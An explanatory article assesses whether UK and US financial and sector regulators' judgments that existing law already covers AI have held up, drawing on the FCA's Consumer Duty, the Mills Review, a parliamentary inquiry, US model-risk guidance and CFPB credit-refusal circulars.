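# Do sector regulators' judgments that existing law already covers AI hold up?

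## What does "existing law covers AI" mean?

A sector regulator is a public body that supervises one kind of business under powers from a legislature. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks, lenders and advisers treat their customers, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees drugs and medical devices. Some regulators instead oversee one subject across the whole economy, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does with personal data. Most of these bodies are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), and governments, parliamentarians and companies have been asking them whether their laws are adequate for it. Many have made a *coverage judgment*, meaning they have answered that the law they already enforce is enough.

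If the judgments are right, a country can do without a new AI statute or agency, and firms can keep working with rules they know. Mistaken judgments may leave gaps open for years because everyone believes someone else is handling them.

Regulators who say existing law covers AI usually point to the wording of their rules. A *technology-neutral rule* applies to an activity or outcome, whatever technology is used. A ban on racial discrimination in lending, for example, binds a bank whether a prejudiced loan officer, a paper scorecard or a machine-learning model turned the applicant down. The advantage of such a rule is that nobody can escape it by buying new software, and the legislature doesn't have to write a definition of AI that would probably date quickly. Some rules, however, assume that a human is carrying out the activity. British road law secures safety by licensing human drivers,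 and the UK government conceded in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that set the country's AI policy, that this structure is "not fit for purpose" when software does the driving.

### Perimeter, rule, guidance and enforcement

People who argue about whether "the law" covers AI often mean different things by "the law". The *regulatory perimeter* is the line between the activities and firms a regulator has power over and those it does not. Sheldon Mills describes the perimeter for British financial regulation in *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance requested by the FCA's board. A firm is inside the perimeter if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, by way of business. The Treasury sets the perimeter, and the FCA can only recommend changes. The FCA warns that a firm that carries on a regulated activity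 without authorisation commits a criminal offence.

Inside the perimeter, firms must obey *rules*. One of these, the FCA's Consumer Duty, matters a good deal for AI. It has been in force since July 2023 and requires firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and help them pursue their financial objectives.

*Guidance* is a regulator's explanation of how it reads a rule, and it usually creates no new duty. According to the FCA's *PERG 1 Introduction to the Perimeter Guidance manual*, the manual's guidance represents the FCA's views and "does not bind the courts", and the FCA may amend or withdraw it as circumstances change. But the FCA will treat a firm that followed the guidance as having complied with the relevant requirement.

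*Enforcement* is a regulator's response to a breach, which can be to investigate, fine, order compensation, withdraw a licence or prosecute. All of this takes money and evidence.

A regulator can issue guidance on its own authority, but changing the perimeter normally takes a minister or a legislature. When a regulator responds to a doubt about AI with new guidance, the guidance can resolve the doubt if it is about what a rule means, but it cannot bring in a company that the perimeter leaves out.

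### The three claims in a coverage judgment

"Existing law covers AI" runs together three claims that can come apart:

- *Applicability*: the law applies to AI.
- *Sufficiency*: the duties in that law would prevent the harm or remedy it.
- *Enforceability*: the regulator can detect breaches and prove them.

The FCA made all three claims in its *AI Update* of April 2024. It wrote that its framework covers firms' use of AI, that many AI risks can be mitigated within existing frameworks, and that there are ways to hold firms to account and compensate consumers.

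Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Lawyers can settle many questions of applicability by reading the statute. Judging sufficiency requires evidence of what happens to borrowers or patients once firms have done what the law asks. Enforceability depends on the regulator's staff, money, technical skill and power to demand records.

British equality law seems to apply well to AI but to be hard to enforce. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that three regulators told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the legal framework for AI discrimination is largely in place, but that they lack capacity. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said that its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. Regulators that want more money have a motive to stress the lack of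 it, but a budget frozen for that long makes their complaint hard to dismiss. Much enforcement is reactive as a result of the shortage, and none of the three bodies can refuse or approve an AI product before launch. An employer who uses a biased hiring tool breaks the law, but may well go unpunished unless a rejected applicant works out what happened.

### One chatbot, two companies

Suppose a woman needs £3,000 to repair her car and asks a chatbot how to borrow it. The chatbot steers her to an expensive loan, although she could have got a cheaper one, and she cannot keep up the repayments.

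The chatbot probably runs on a *general-purpose model*, an AI model that can be used for many tasks and is built into many products. The British government uses the term "foundation model" for much the same thing. The *provider* is the company that developed the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it on customers or staff. A bank's help page, a homework tool and a travel site may all use one provider's model at the same time.

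When a bank deploys an AI model for lending, existing law clearly applies. The bank holds a licence, lending is a regulated activity, and the Consumer Duty governs how the bank treats the customer. The law applies even if the bank bought the model from another company, because the FCA holds firms that use AI responsible for complying with its rules.

It is less certain that existing law is sufficient. The duty to avoid foreseeable harm does not specify how many conversations the bank must test, or what share of bad recommendations is tolerable. Mills reports that as conversations become more personalised and change from moment to moment, firms find it harder to show that customers understood what they were choosing. The bank might test a thousand typical enquiries in good faith and still miss the phrasing this customer used. The law looks stronger on remedy than on prevention, because she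 can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award redress.

She has to notice the problem first, though, so enforceability matters too. Someone who takes a bad loan on the advice of a fluent, friendly chatbot may conclude only that she is bad with money. If she does complain, the ombudsman needs the transcript. To show that the bank has a general problem and not one unlucky customer, the FCA needs many transcripts, and probably a record of which model version produced them. The bank can supply these if it kept them.

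Suppose instead that a company with no financial licence offers the chatbot as a general assistant that also answers questions about money. She sees the same words on her screen, but whether financial law applies at all now depends on details she would never think about. Credit broking, which includes introducing a person who wants a loan to a lender, is a regulated activity in the UK. If the chatbot sends her details to the lender and the company earns a commission, the company is probably broking without authorisation, which is the criminal offence mentioned above. If the chatbot only describes some loans and praises one of them, and she finds the lender's website herself, there may have been no introduction, and the FCA's conduct rules may not reach the company. Mills identifies this as a pressure point because general-purpose applications can shape decisions "without clearly undertaking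 regulated activities", and referral deals or paid placement could blur the line further.

Mills writes that general consumer law may still give her redress in some cases. He also cites a 2025 paper in which the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, found that how well this technology-neutral law works can depend on context. A false statement about the interest rate would be a fairly clear wrong, but a poor recommendation with no false statement is a harder case, because a ban on misleading people does not require anyone to find them something suitable.

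The law is hardest to enforce here. The FCA does not supervise the company or receive routine reports from it, and the company's users lack the formal routes to redress that a bank's customers have. In consumer research for the review, about 26% of people said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and people had limited awareness that they would lack this recourse. Who put the chatbot online can therefore determine whether a bad recommendation falls under a demanding duty with a free complaints route or under a general law of uncertain reach.

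Both versions would be more complicated with an *AI agent*, an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying or sending, with limited human approval. An agent could fill in and submit the loan application. That would probably strengthen the argument that the unlicensed company is broking, but would also make it less safe for any lender to assume that a person has read the terms.

### Where the judgments come from

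The British programme started with the white paper of 29 March 2023, in which ministers proposed no new AI regulator and, initially, no new legislation. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own remits: AI systems should be safe and secure, people should be able to find out how they work, they should treat people fairly, somebody should be accountable for them, and people they harm should be able to challenge the result. A serious argument for this approach is that risk depends on use. A chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop does not need the controls that a similar one needs in medical diagnosis, and the medical regulator already employs the people who understand diagnosis. Ministers thought a separate AI regulator would duplicate the work of existing regulators and probably contradict them.

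The UK government acknowledged gaps in the same document. It wrote that it was not yet clear whether consumer rights law would give the right level of protection for products and services that include AI. Some regulators had told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for applying the principles. The plan included a central function to look for obstacles in regulators' remits, powers and capabilities. These match the three claims fairly well: a narrow remit threatens applicability, weak powers threaten sufficiency and enforceability, and limited capability threatens enforceability. The initial approach created no new rights or routes to redress.

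In February 2024 ministers wrote to regulators to ask about their progress on AI. Thirteen replied, including the nuclear safety regulator and the schools inspectorate, and the UK government published their replies on 1 May in *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). The government had asked each of them to analyse the AI risks in its field and to compare its current capability with what it would need, which is much more than asking whether existing law applies to AI. It also announced £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills, or about £770,000 each if split evenly among those thirteen.

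Linklaters' *Charting the course for AI*, a law firm's summary of the digital and financial regulators' replies, reports a consensus that existing frameworks and forthcoming powers could deal with the AI risks that existed at the time. The evidence behind the replies was sometimes thin. Woods and Breeden (2024), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told ministers that their framework had proven "well equipped to capture regulated firms' use" of AI, and cited the responses to their own consultation as confirmation. Consultation responses are opinions about rules, often from firms that would bear the cost of new ones. And saying that a framework captures firms' use of AI means only that it applies to that use. The two also wrote that "technology-agnostic does not mean technology-blind", and promised to keep the approach under review.

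The thirteen replies also do not amount to a single national judgment. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024) points out that the ICO and the FCA have fairness rules they can apply to AI, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, has no direct power over fairness in AI.

Later political statements were somewhat less cautious. In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to *AI regulation in the UK*, an early 2026 survey by the law firm Bird & Bird. The government also changed what it asked of regulators. In January 2026, according to TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI*, it asked the Bank and its prudential arm for a plan to enable safe AI innovation, with annual reports on how their regulation helps innovation and growth. A regulator can answer that request well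 without establishing whether its duties prevent harm.

The best-known American statement came out on 25 April 2023, less than a month after the white paper. Four federal bodies issued it jointly: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023) quotes its central line, that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

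This is a narrower position than the British one. The agency heads said that existing law applies to AI and promised to enforce it vigorously, but none of them claimed in the announcement that existing duties would prevent every harm. The CFPB had taken a similarly narrow position in a May 2022 circular, which told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining why they had refused someone credit. The circular could not settle whether the reasons a lender extracts from an opaque model are the true ones or are useful to the applicant, which is a question of whether the law is sufficient. Enforcement also depends on whether an agency's leaders continue to keep their promise.

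By September 2026 the preference for existing regulators had become an international position. G20 ministers agreed in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) to apply existing sector frameworks to new technologies "where appropriate", to limit new regulation to matters that existing law cannot adequately address, and to update old requirements when evidence shows that they no longer fit. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that all members endorsed the non-binding text on 2 September, and presented it as a call to avoid new AI regulators. The principles themselves set only a presumption in favour of existing law, with room for exceptions.

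TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) criticises the agreement for shifting the burden onto agencies "ill-equipped for autonomous systems". The article offers little evidence that the agencies are ill-equipped, but the presumption does make a mistaken coverage judgment more serious, because somebody now has to show that existing law falls short before a government writes new law. The regulator that has already declared the law adequate is often best placed to show this.

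### Five outcomes

What would show that a coverage judgment was right? Regulators rarely say in advance, so the test has to come from what happened afterwards.

| Outcome | Evidence that puts a judgment there |
|---|---|
| Held | A regulator or court applied the existing rule to harm involving AI, established the breach, and stopped or remedied the harm, with no change in the law. |
| Held with added guidance | The same, but firms or courts needed the regulator's explanation of how the rule works for AI. |
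| Held only after the law was amended | A legislature or minister changed a duty, a power or the perimeter, and the regulator could then deal with a harm that had been beyond it. |
| Failed | A court ruled that the law does not reach the conduct, or the regulator found that it lacked the power to act, or the harm carried on although the regulator had used the powers it had. |
| Not yet tested | No case or measured result shows whether the duties work and whether the regulator can prove a breach. |

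A judgment holds up only if all three claims do. If a court has confirmed only that a statute applies to AI, that establishes applicability, but the judgment as a whole is still untested. A single successful case shows only that a regulator could prove one breach, perhaps an unusually blatant one. Settlements are even weaker evidence, because a firm may pay to end the matter without any court having agreed with the regulator's reading of the law.

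It is easy to give guidance too much weight. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, maintains that its existing framework is appropriate for AI, and it published additional AI guidance in May 2025. Bird & Bird found that Ofgem had taken no enforcement action specifically related to AI, so on that evidence its judgment belongs in the last row of the table, even though the guidance makes it look like the second. Guidance shows that a regulator thought firms needed help, but not that the help worked.

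Legislatures amend statutes for many reasons, so an amendment counts against a regulator's judgment that existing law covers AI only if it fills a gap the regulator had denied. A regulator that called its law adequate "for now" in 2024 may well have been right at the time, even if the legislature amends the law in 2026. Each judgment should therefore be assessed as of its date and for the uses it addressed. The same judgment may hold for a bank's chatbot but not for an agent that moves the customer's money.

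The claim that existing law covers AI is hardest to assess when the regulator has brought no cases. When Bird & Bird made its survey, neither the FCA nor Ofgem had taken enforcement action over AI. Firms may be complying. Breaches may have gone unnoticed, or supervisors may have dealt with them informally, or the regulator may have punished the conduct under an ordinary heading without mentioning the software. The conduct may also fall outside the regulator's perimeter, in which case it cannot breach the regulator's rules, however much harm it causes. The unlicensed company in the loan example could send thousands of borrowers to the wrong lender without adding to the FCA's count of enforcement actions. How much an empty record proves depends on how likely the regulator was to catch any breach, and that likelihood may be low for a body that mostly waits for complaints.

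## Have financial regulators' judgments held up?

Finance is probably the sector where existing law has the best chance of covering AI. Banks and insurers need a licence, supervisors can demand their records, and lenders were using statistical models to score borrowers decades before chatbots were sold. Regulators in both the United Kingdom and the United States initially said their existing rules were enough. UK regulators have kept that position and spent much of 2026 explaining what the rules mean. US bank regulators removed the newest kinds of AI from their main guidance on models in April 2026.

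### What the British rules require

The FCA relies mainly on the Consumer Duty and on a regime that makes named managers answerable for what their firms do. Under the Duty, firms must aim for four outcomes: products that suit the people who buy them, fair value, communications that customers can understand, and adequate support. Firms must collect evidence on whether customers get these outcomes, and their boards must review it at least once a year. A bank therefore can't defend a harmful chatbot just by showing that its staff followed its launch procedure.

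The Duty gives less guidance on how much testing is enough. Suppose a bank's chatbot makes a harmful recommendation once in every 1,000 conversations, and the bank tests 1,000 conversations before launch. The test has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful recommendation, the bank would need to test about 3,000 conversations that resemble those of real customers. If the chatbot handles two million conversations a year, it will make about 2,000 harmful recommendations. The customers' lawyer would argue that this harm was foreseeable because everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, while the bank would argue that it tested carefully and found no mistakes.

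When the Duty was new, the FCA's board, which is responsible for enforcing it, raised questions about whether it was sufficient for AI. *FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, quotes minutes in which the board asked how anyone could "foresee harm" from the operation of AI and how firms could give customers appropriate disclosure about it.

The Senior Managers Regime makes individuals accountable by requiring regulators to approve the people who hold a firm's most important posts, each of whom has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, provided it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. No post is specifically for AI, so in a bank, responsibility would usually fall to the executives in charge of technology and risk, and to whoever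 runs the business line that uses the system.

The TSB case is a good precedent for applying this regime to technology that a firm buys from a supplier. In April 2018 the British bank moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. The following April, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the supplier. No AI was involved, but the case shows that blaming the vendor is a poor defence. However, the case took five years and involved a failure that every customer could see.

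The PRA's own supervisory statement on models, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It sets out five principles: banks should identify their models and rank them by risk, govern them, develop and use them carefully, have independent people validate them, and limit the damage when a model performs badly. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text. But SS1/23 applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, which excludes many smaller banks and all insurers.

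The argument that these rules are enough is reasonable, especially when AI changes so fast. Mills counted more than 20 frontier AI model releases between late 2025 and July 2026. A rule written for the first might have made little sense for the last, and the FCA would have needed to consult on every revision.

The FCA held to this position when asked for more specific standards. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reports that some respondents to an FCA consultation wanted defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI-generated advice. They worried that systems might make errors or give incomplete information, and that consumers might engage only superficially with recommendations. The FCA answered that its existing frameworks could already handle any risks, which was a strong claim given that it had not yet brought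 an AI case.

### The Treasury Committee's challenge

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the financial regulators, carried out the first serious outside examination of the judgment. It opened an inquiry in February 2025 and published its report on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). The committee concluded that the regulators' "wait and see" approach was exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

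More than 75% of UK financial firms were already using AI, with insurers and international banks in the lead, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. In its report, the committee worried about opaque credit and insurance decisions, products tailored so finely that disadvantaged customers lose access to them, and misleading financial advice from AI search tools that no financial regulator supervises. It also worried about fraud and the industry's dependence on a few American technology companies.

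These were mostly risks that witnesses described. Neither the committee nor the regulators had measurements of how many customers AI had harmed, even though the regulators asserted that their rules dealt with the problem. The best data came from a survey of firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024. In it, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, largely because they had bought them from other companies. The regulators' regime depends on managers taking reasonable steps. A manager can supervise a supplier without understanding every detail of its product, but it is hard to know which steps are reasonable for a system that the firm only partly understands.

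MPs asked for three measures by the end of 2026. They wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems they oversee. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that they also asked the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would give the financial regulators direct powers over the services those companies supply to the industry.

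The law on critical third parties shows that legislation can cover a risk before it has any practical effect. Parliament created the power in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. But regulators can use them only on companies the Treasury has designated, and by January 2026 it had designated none. British law therefore covered a bank's dependence on a large AI supplier, but no supplier had yet had to do anything as a result.

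### The replies of April 2026

The committee published the replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April, and the law blog Regulation Tomorrow summarises them. The Treasury said existing rules required firms to manage risks from technology, including AI. It also said it expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during 2026.

The Bank of England denied that it was taking a wait-and-see approach. It said that its 2023 model risk principles were technology-neutral but deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and that it would build on them in 2026. The PRA had made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for the year. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The closest the Bank came to the stress tests was a project with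 foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and find out when they might all buy or sell together.

Much of what the Bank listed was monitoring, discussion and research, which a sceptic could fairly call waiting and seeing. But the 2023 principles were a real intervention, made before most banks were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for anything important. It is also hard to design a useful test for trading agents before anybody knows how they behave in groups, which the Bank might learn from the simulations.

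The FCA's reply was weaker as evidence. It described a year of talks with industry and its "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms can experiment with AI using real-world datasets and borrowed computing power. It said this work was underpinned by its *AI Update* of April 2024, which explains how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply. But the committee had asked for new guidance because it doubted that such explanations were enough, so citing the earlier document does little to support the FCA's case. The FCA also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots within the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, while maintaining that its own law needed no change. These positions are compatible because the harms differ, but they show that the FCA did not oppose new AI legislation in principle.

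### The Mills Review

The FCA's board had meanwhile commissioned the study by Sheldon Mills, which appeared in July 2026. It asked him to work out how AI could transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond. That task is broader and more speculative than checking whether the present rules protect customers, so the review is not an audit of those rules. Mills drew on 140 written submissions, panels and roundtables in the UK and abroad, and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

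The FCA's survey is useful evidence of what consumers want, but a survey of intentions cannot show whether the Consumer Duty prevents harm. The FCA reports that 20% of consumers would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set. It set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and other characteristics so that the sample would resemble users of retail finance. However, people are not very good at predicting whether they will use a product they have only read about.

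Mills found that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound". He writes that respondents wanted clarity about how to apply the existing rules, not changes to the system, and that no firm argued for a different model of senior managers' accountability. The law firm HSF Kramer highlights the review's description of the framework as a "credible foundation" for a financial system that runs on AI.

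Mills knows the regime very well, but in reaching this verdict he was partly assessing his own work, for the organisation that enforces it. He says in his foreword that he was proud to help build the FCA's outcomes-based approach through the Consumer Duty. The agreement among respondents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because regulated firms have good reasons to prefer flexible principles to detailed rules, and some respondents to the earlier FCA consultation wanted defined standards.

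The firms' request for clarity had limits. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from an industry body, says that some members wanted worked examples, particularly for cases involving long supply chains and unregulated technology companies. Others insisted that any examples "must not harden into de facto prescriptive rules". An example has to settle a question to be of much use to a compliance officer, and it then acts partly as a rule, so the FCA can't fully satisfy both groups.

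Mills is more worried in his analysis than in his headline verdict. He writes that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change over time and firms depend on outside providers. He thinks full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework". The Duty and the Senior Managers Regime were not designed to catch the change he considers most significant, because both apply to one firm at a time.

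Suppose five lenders all build their affordability checks on the same provider's model. Each tests its own system, documents the results and puts a senior manager in charge. Then the provider updates the model, which makes it slightly more likely to reject people with irregular incomes. Freelancers whom one lender would once have refused and another accepted now get refusals from all five. Each lender might see only a small dip in approvals, and its manager might well have taken every reasonable step. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the lenders and trace the pattern to the provider, which none of them controls.

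Mills therefore recommends that supervisors look at the whole system as well as single firms, and that the FCA use its own AI tools to spot patterns across firms. He also recommends adapting the regulatory perimeter, monitoring the move to autonomous models and changing the regulatory frameworks to match, and laying the foundations for finance carried out by AI agents. He would expand the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms test AI, and create a public-interest service to help people manage money. It is up to the FCA's board and executives to decide on all seven recommendations.

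Some of this is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. A sound framework can still need maintenance, but a recommendation to adapt the perimeter concerns the law's reach, which guidance cannot extend. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review the perimeter within three to six months and to leave the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged.

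### Guidance arrives

The FCA had promised examples of good and poor practice before Mills reported. FOW (2026), a trade publication, covered an 8 June blog post by Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, who said the examples would have to be based on firms' latest experience. In the post, the FCA listed the questions it hoped to help with, including how firms test models, how they treat vulnerable customers fairly and how they explain decisions that AI has influenced. A firm that can't answer these basic questions would struggle to show that it complies with the Duty.

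The FCA published the examples on 19 October 2026 as *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing on its supervisory work, its conversations with industry and its AI Lab. According to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, republished in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), they concentrate on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running when something breaks). In an accompanying speech, the FCA said it was working Mills's recommendations into its current projects. In late November it followed up with expectations for AI agents, which O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, summarises as a call for clear limits.

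The FCA met the committee's deadline about ten weeks early. According to the briefing, the guidance was necessary because firms liked the FCA's policy of having no AI-specific rules but had found it challenging to work out how existing rules applied to AI in new and untested situations. Banks face a further complication because they also answer to the PRA, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the two regulators' coordination on AI as still improving.

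The FCA could say that its judgment has been confirmed. A parliamentary committee and a review commissioned by the FCA's own board both examined the framework, and the wording of the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime did not change. The FCA is now explaining its broad principles as new cases arise, as regulators with such principles are supposed to do. The sequence can also be read as a gradual revision of the FCA's judgment. It said in April 2024 that its framework covered firms' use of AI, and in December 2025 that it could handle any risks. By October 2026 it was publishing examples because firms could not tell what the framework required, and it had received a recommendation to adapt the regulatory perimeter.

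The second reading fits the events better, though the revision is smaller than critics might like. Nothing that happened in 2026 casts doubt on whether the rules apply to licensed firms. But the claim that the rules are sufficient is now more qualified, because it depends on guidance that took 30 months to arrive and on a regulatory perimeter that may have to change.

Claims about whether the FCA can enforce the rules are still mostly predictions. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that supervision and enforcement are about to get tougher, after the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. Lawyers who sell compliance advice have an interest in issuing such warnings, and a failing is not necessarily a breach of a rule. Still, the number of firms suggests that the FCA can detect problems inside firms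 better than its lack of AI cases implied. It also means that the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, both in force for years, had not prevented problems at many firms.

The FCA has also signalled that it will be lenient. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in December 2025 that the regulator would not pursue firms every time something went wrong with AI, but would intervene when they left egregious failures unaddressed. That may be a sensible way to encourage careful experiments, but it makes a shortage of enforcement cases even weaker evidence that firms are complying.

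### How American banks manage model risk

The American story turns on a single piece of guidance. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks how to control the risk that a model is wrong or that somebody misuses it. The Fed's version is known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, the process goes roughly like this:

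1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with its owner, its purpose and its importance to the business.
2. The developers choose the data and the method, and write down the assumptions and known weaknesses.
3. People who did not build the model, and who have enough skill and standing to object, validate it. They ask whether the design makes sense for the purpose, and compare its results with real outcomes or with another model.
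4. The bank approves the model for stated uses, often with limits such as a maximum loan size.
5. Staff monitor the model in use, and validate it again if it changes or starts to perform badly. Internal auditors check that all of this is really happening.

Comparing predictions with real outcomes is called back-testing, and it is the strongest part of the method. Suppose the model puts 10,000 borrowers in a group with a predicted default rate of 4%. The bank should expect about 400 defaults. If defaults were independent of one another, chance would typically move that figure by only about 20 in either direction, so it would not explain 620 defaults. The cause might be a recession, which pushes many people into default together, or the model might be wrong, and the bank has reason to investigate in either case.

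A chatbot built on a general-purpose model is difficult to put through these steps. Its answers are text, so the bank has no predicted rate to compare with actual outcomes. It has to decide what counts as an error and have people or another model grade a sample. The validator can't say much about the design if the provider keeps the training data and methods secret. The provider may also change the model on its own schedule, and customers will use the chatbot for purposes not listed in the inventory. With an AI agent, a series of actions that are each harmless alone can also end in a payment that nobody wanted.

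Before 2026, the regulators nonetheless presented the 2011 guidance as part of their answer to AI. In a 2018 speech, Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, said it applied to complex models, including AI algorithms. When five federal agencies asked the public about banks' use of AI in March 2021, they listed the 2011 document among the relevant existing guidance. The OCC's August 2021 examination handbook also discussed AI as part of model risk. This was a fair position for the machine-learning models of that period. A machine-learning model that predicts defaults is harder to interpret than a traditional scorecard, but a bank can back-test it in the same way.

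### The exclusion of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Fed issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the bulletin, the guidance does not cover generative AI and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The agencies narrowed the guidance in other ways. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software. Banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance. The agencies also rescinded several older documents, including the 2021 handbook and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

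Banking law still covers generative AI, even though the guidance now excludes it. Federal safety-and-soundness standards require banks to have internal controls and information systems suited to their risks, and separate guidance from 2023 covers the risks of relying on suppliers. An examiner who found a bank letting an untested AI agent move customers' money could act under those general standards. Excluding generative AI may even be the more honest course, because validators who had to apply the 2011 steps to a chatbot could have produced long documents that looked like assurance but gave the bank very little information.

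But general standards are much vaguer than the guidance they now have to stand in for. They require a bank to control its risks, while the 2011 text set out specific steps, such as listing its models, having independent people challenge them and checking predictions against outcomes. The exclusion would have been an ordinary update if the agencies had published an alternative method for generative AI on the same day. Instead, they promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which is how an agency gathers views when it has not yet decided what to do.

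Britain's SS1/23 grew out of the same tradition as the American guidance and defines a model in similar language. The main difference is that the British definition accepts qualitative output. A bank that runs the same customer-service assistant in London and New York may therefore have to treat it as a model under the PRA's principles, while the American guidance on models leaves it out. The PRA thinks its principles can cover the new systems, but the American agencies decided that theirs should not. Neither side has published results showing which approach leads to fewer bad outcomes for customers or banks.

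### What the auditors found

A year before the exclusion, Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed how federal regulators oversee AI in *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (May 2025). It found that they rely mainly on existing laws, guidance and examinations that focus on the biggest risks, and it recommended no new powers for most of the agencies. This is moderately good evidence for relying on existing law, because the GAO has no stake in the regulators' reputations, but it did not measure the effect on borrowers.

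The exception was the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, the member-owned lenders. The GAO found that the NCUA's guidance on model risk was too limited in scope and detail to guide credit unions in managing AI models. It also found that the NCUA has no authority to examine the technology companies that supply credit unions, although bank regulators can examine banks' suppliers.

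The second gap is more serious. A small credit union is unlikely to build its own AI, so it buys a lending model or a chatbot from a company that may serve hundreds of others. The NCUA can ask each credit union about the product, but the people who could explain how it works are at the supplier, and the NCUA can't make them answer. It briefly had the power to do so when Congress was worried about the millennium computer bug, but that power expired at the end of 2001. In 2015 and again in 2025, the GAO urged Congress to restore it.

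To address the first gap, the GAO recommended that the NCUA expand its guidance to cover more types of models, and the NCUA generally agreed. Eleven months later, the bank regulators narrowed their own guidance, which had been more comprehensive than the NCUA's.

### Explaining a refusal

The CFPB's May 2022 circular, on lenders that use complex models to refuse credit, relied on a law that entitles people who are refused credit to the specific main reasons. A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with lenders that pick the nearest reason from a standard form. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to say more about which purchases counted against the customer.

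Lenders can try to comply by asking how the score would change if one fact about the applicant were different. For example, an applicant might score 540 when the pass mark is 580. If an average level of card debt would raise the score to 575, and an average length of credit history would raise it only to 552, the lender will name card debt as the main reason for the refusal. But facts about applicants tend to be correlated. Someone with a short credit history often has low card limits, so even a small balance makes them look heavily indebted. Different methods of calculating how much each fact contributed to the score can then produce different reasons for the same refusal, all of them defensible. The circulars did not specify which method to use.

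The agency's priorities then changed with the administration. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice, including a 2024 circular on the algorithmic scores that employers use to judge workers. The duty to explain a refusal of credit survived because it comes from a statute and a binding regulation, which the agency cannot change by withdrawing guidance. But the agency can decide on its own how clearly to explain that duty and how hard to look for breaches.

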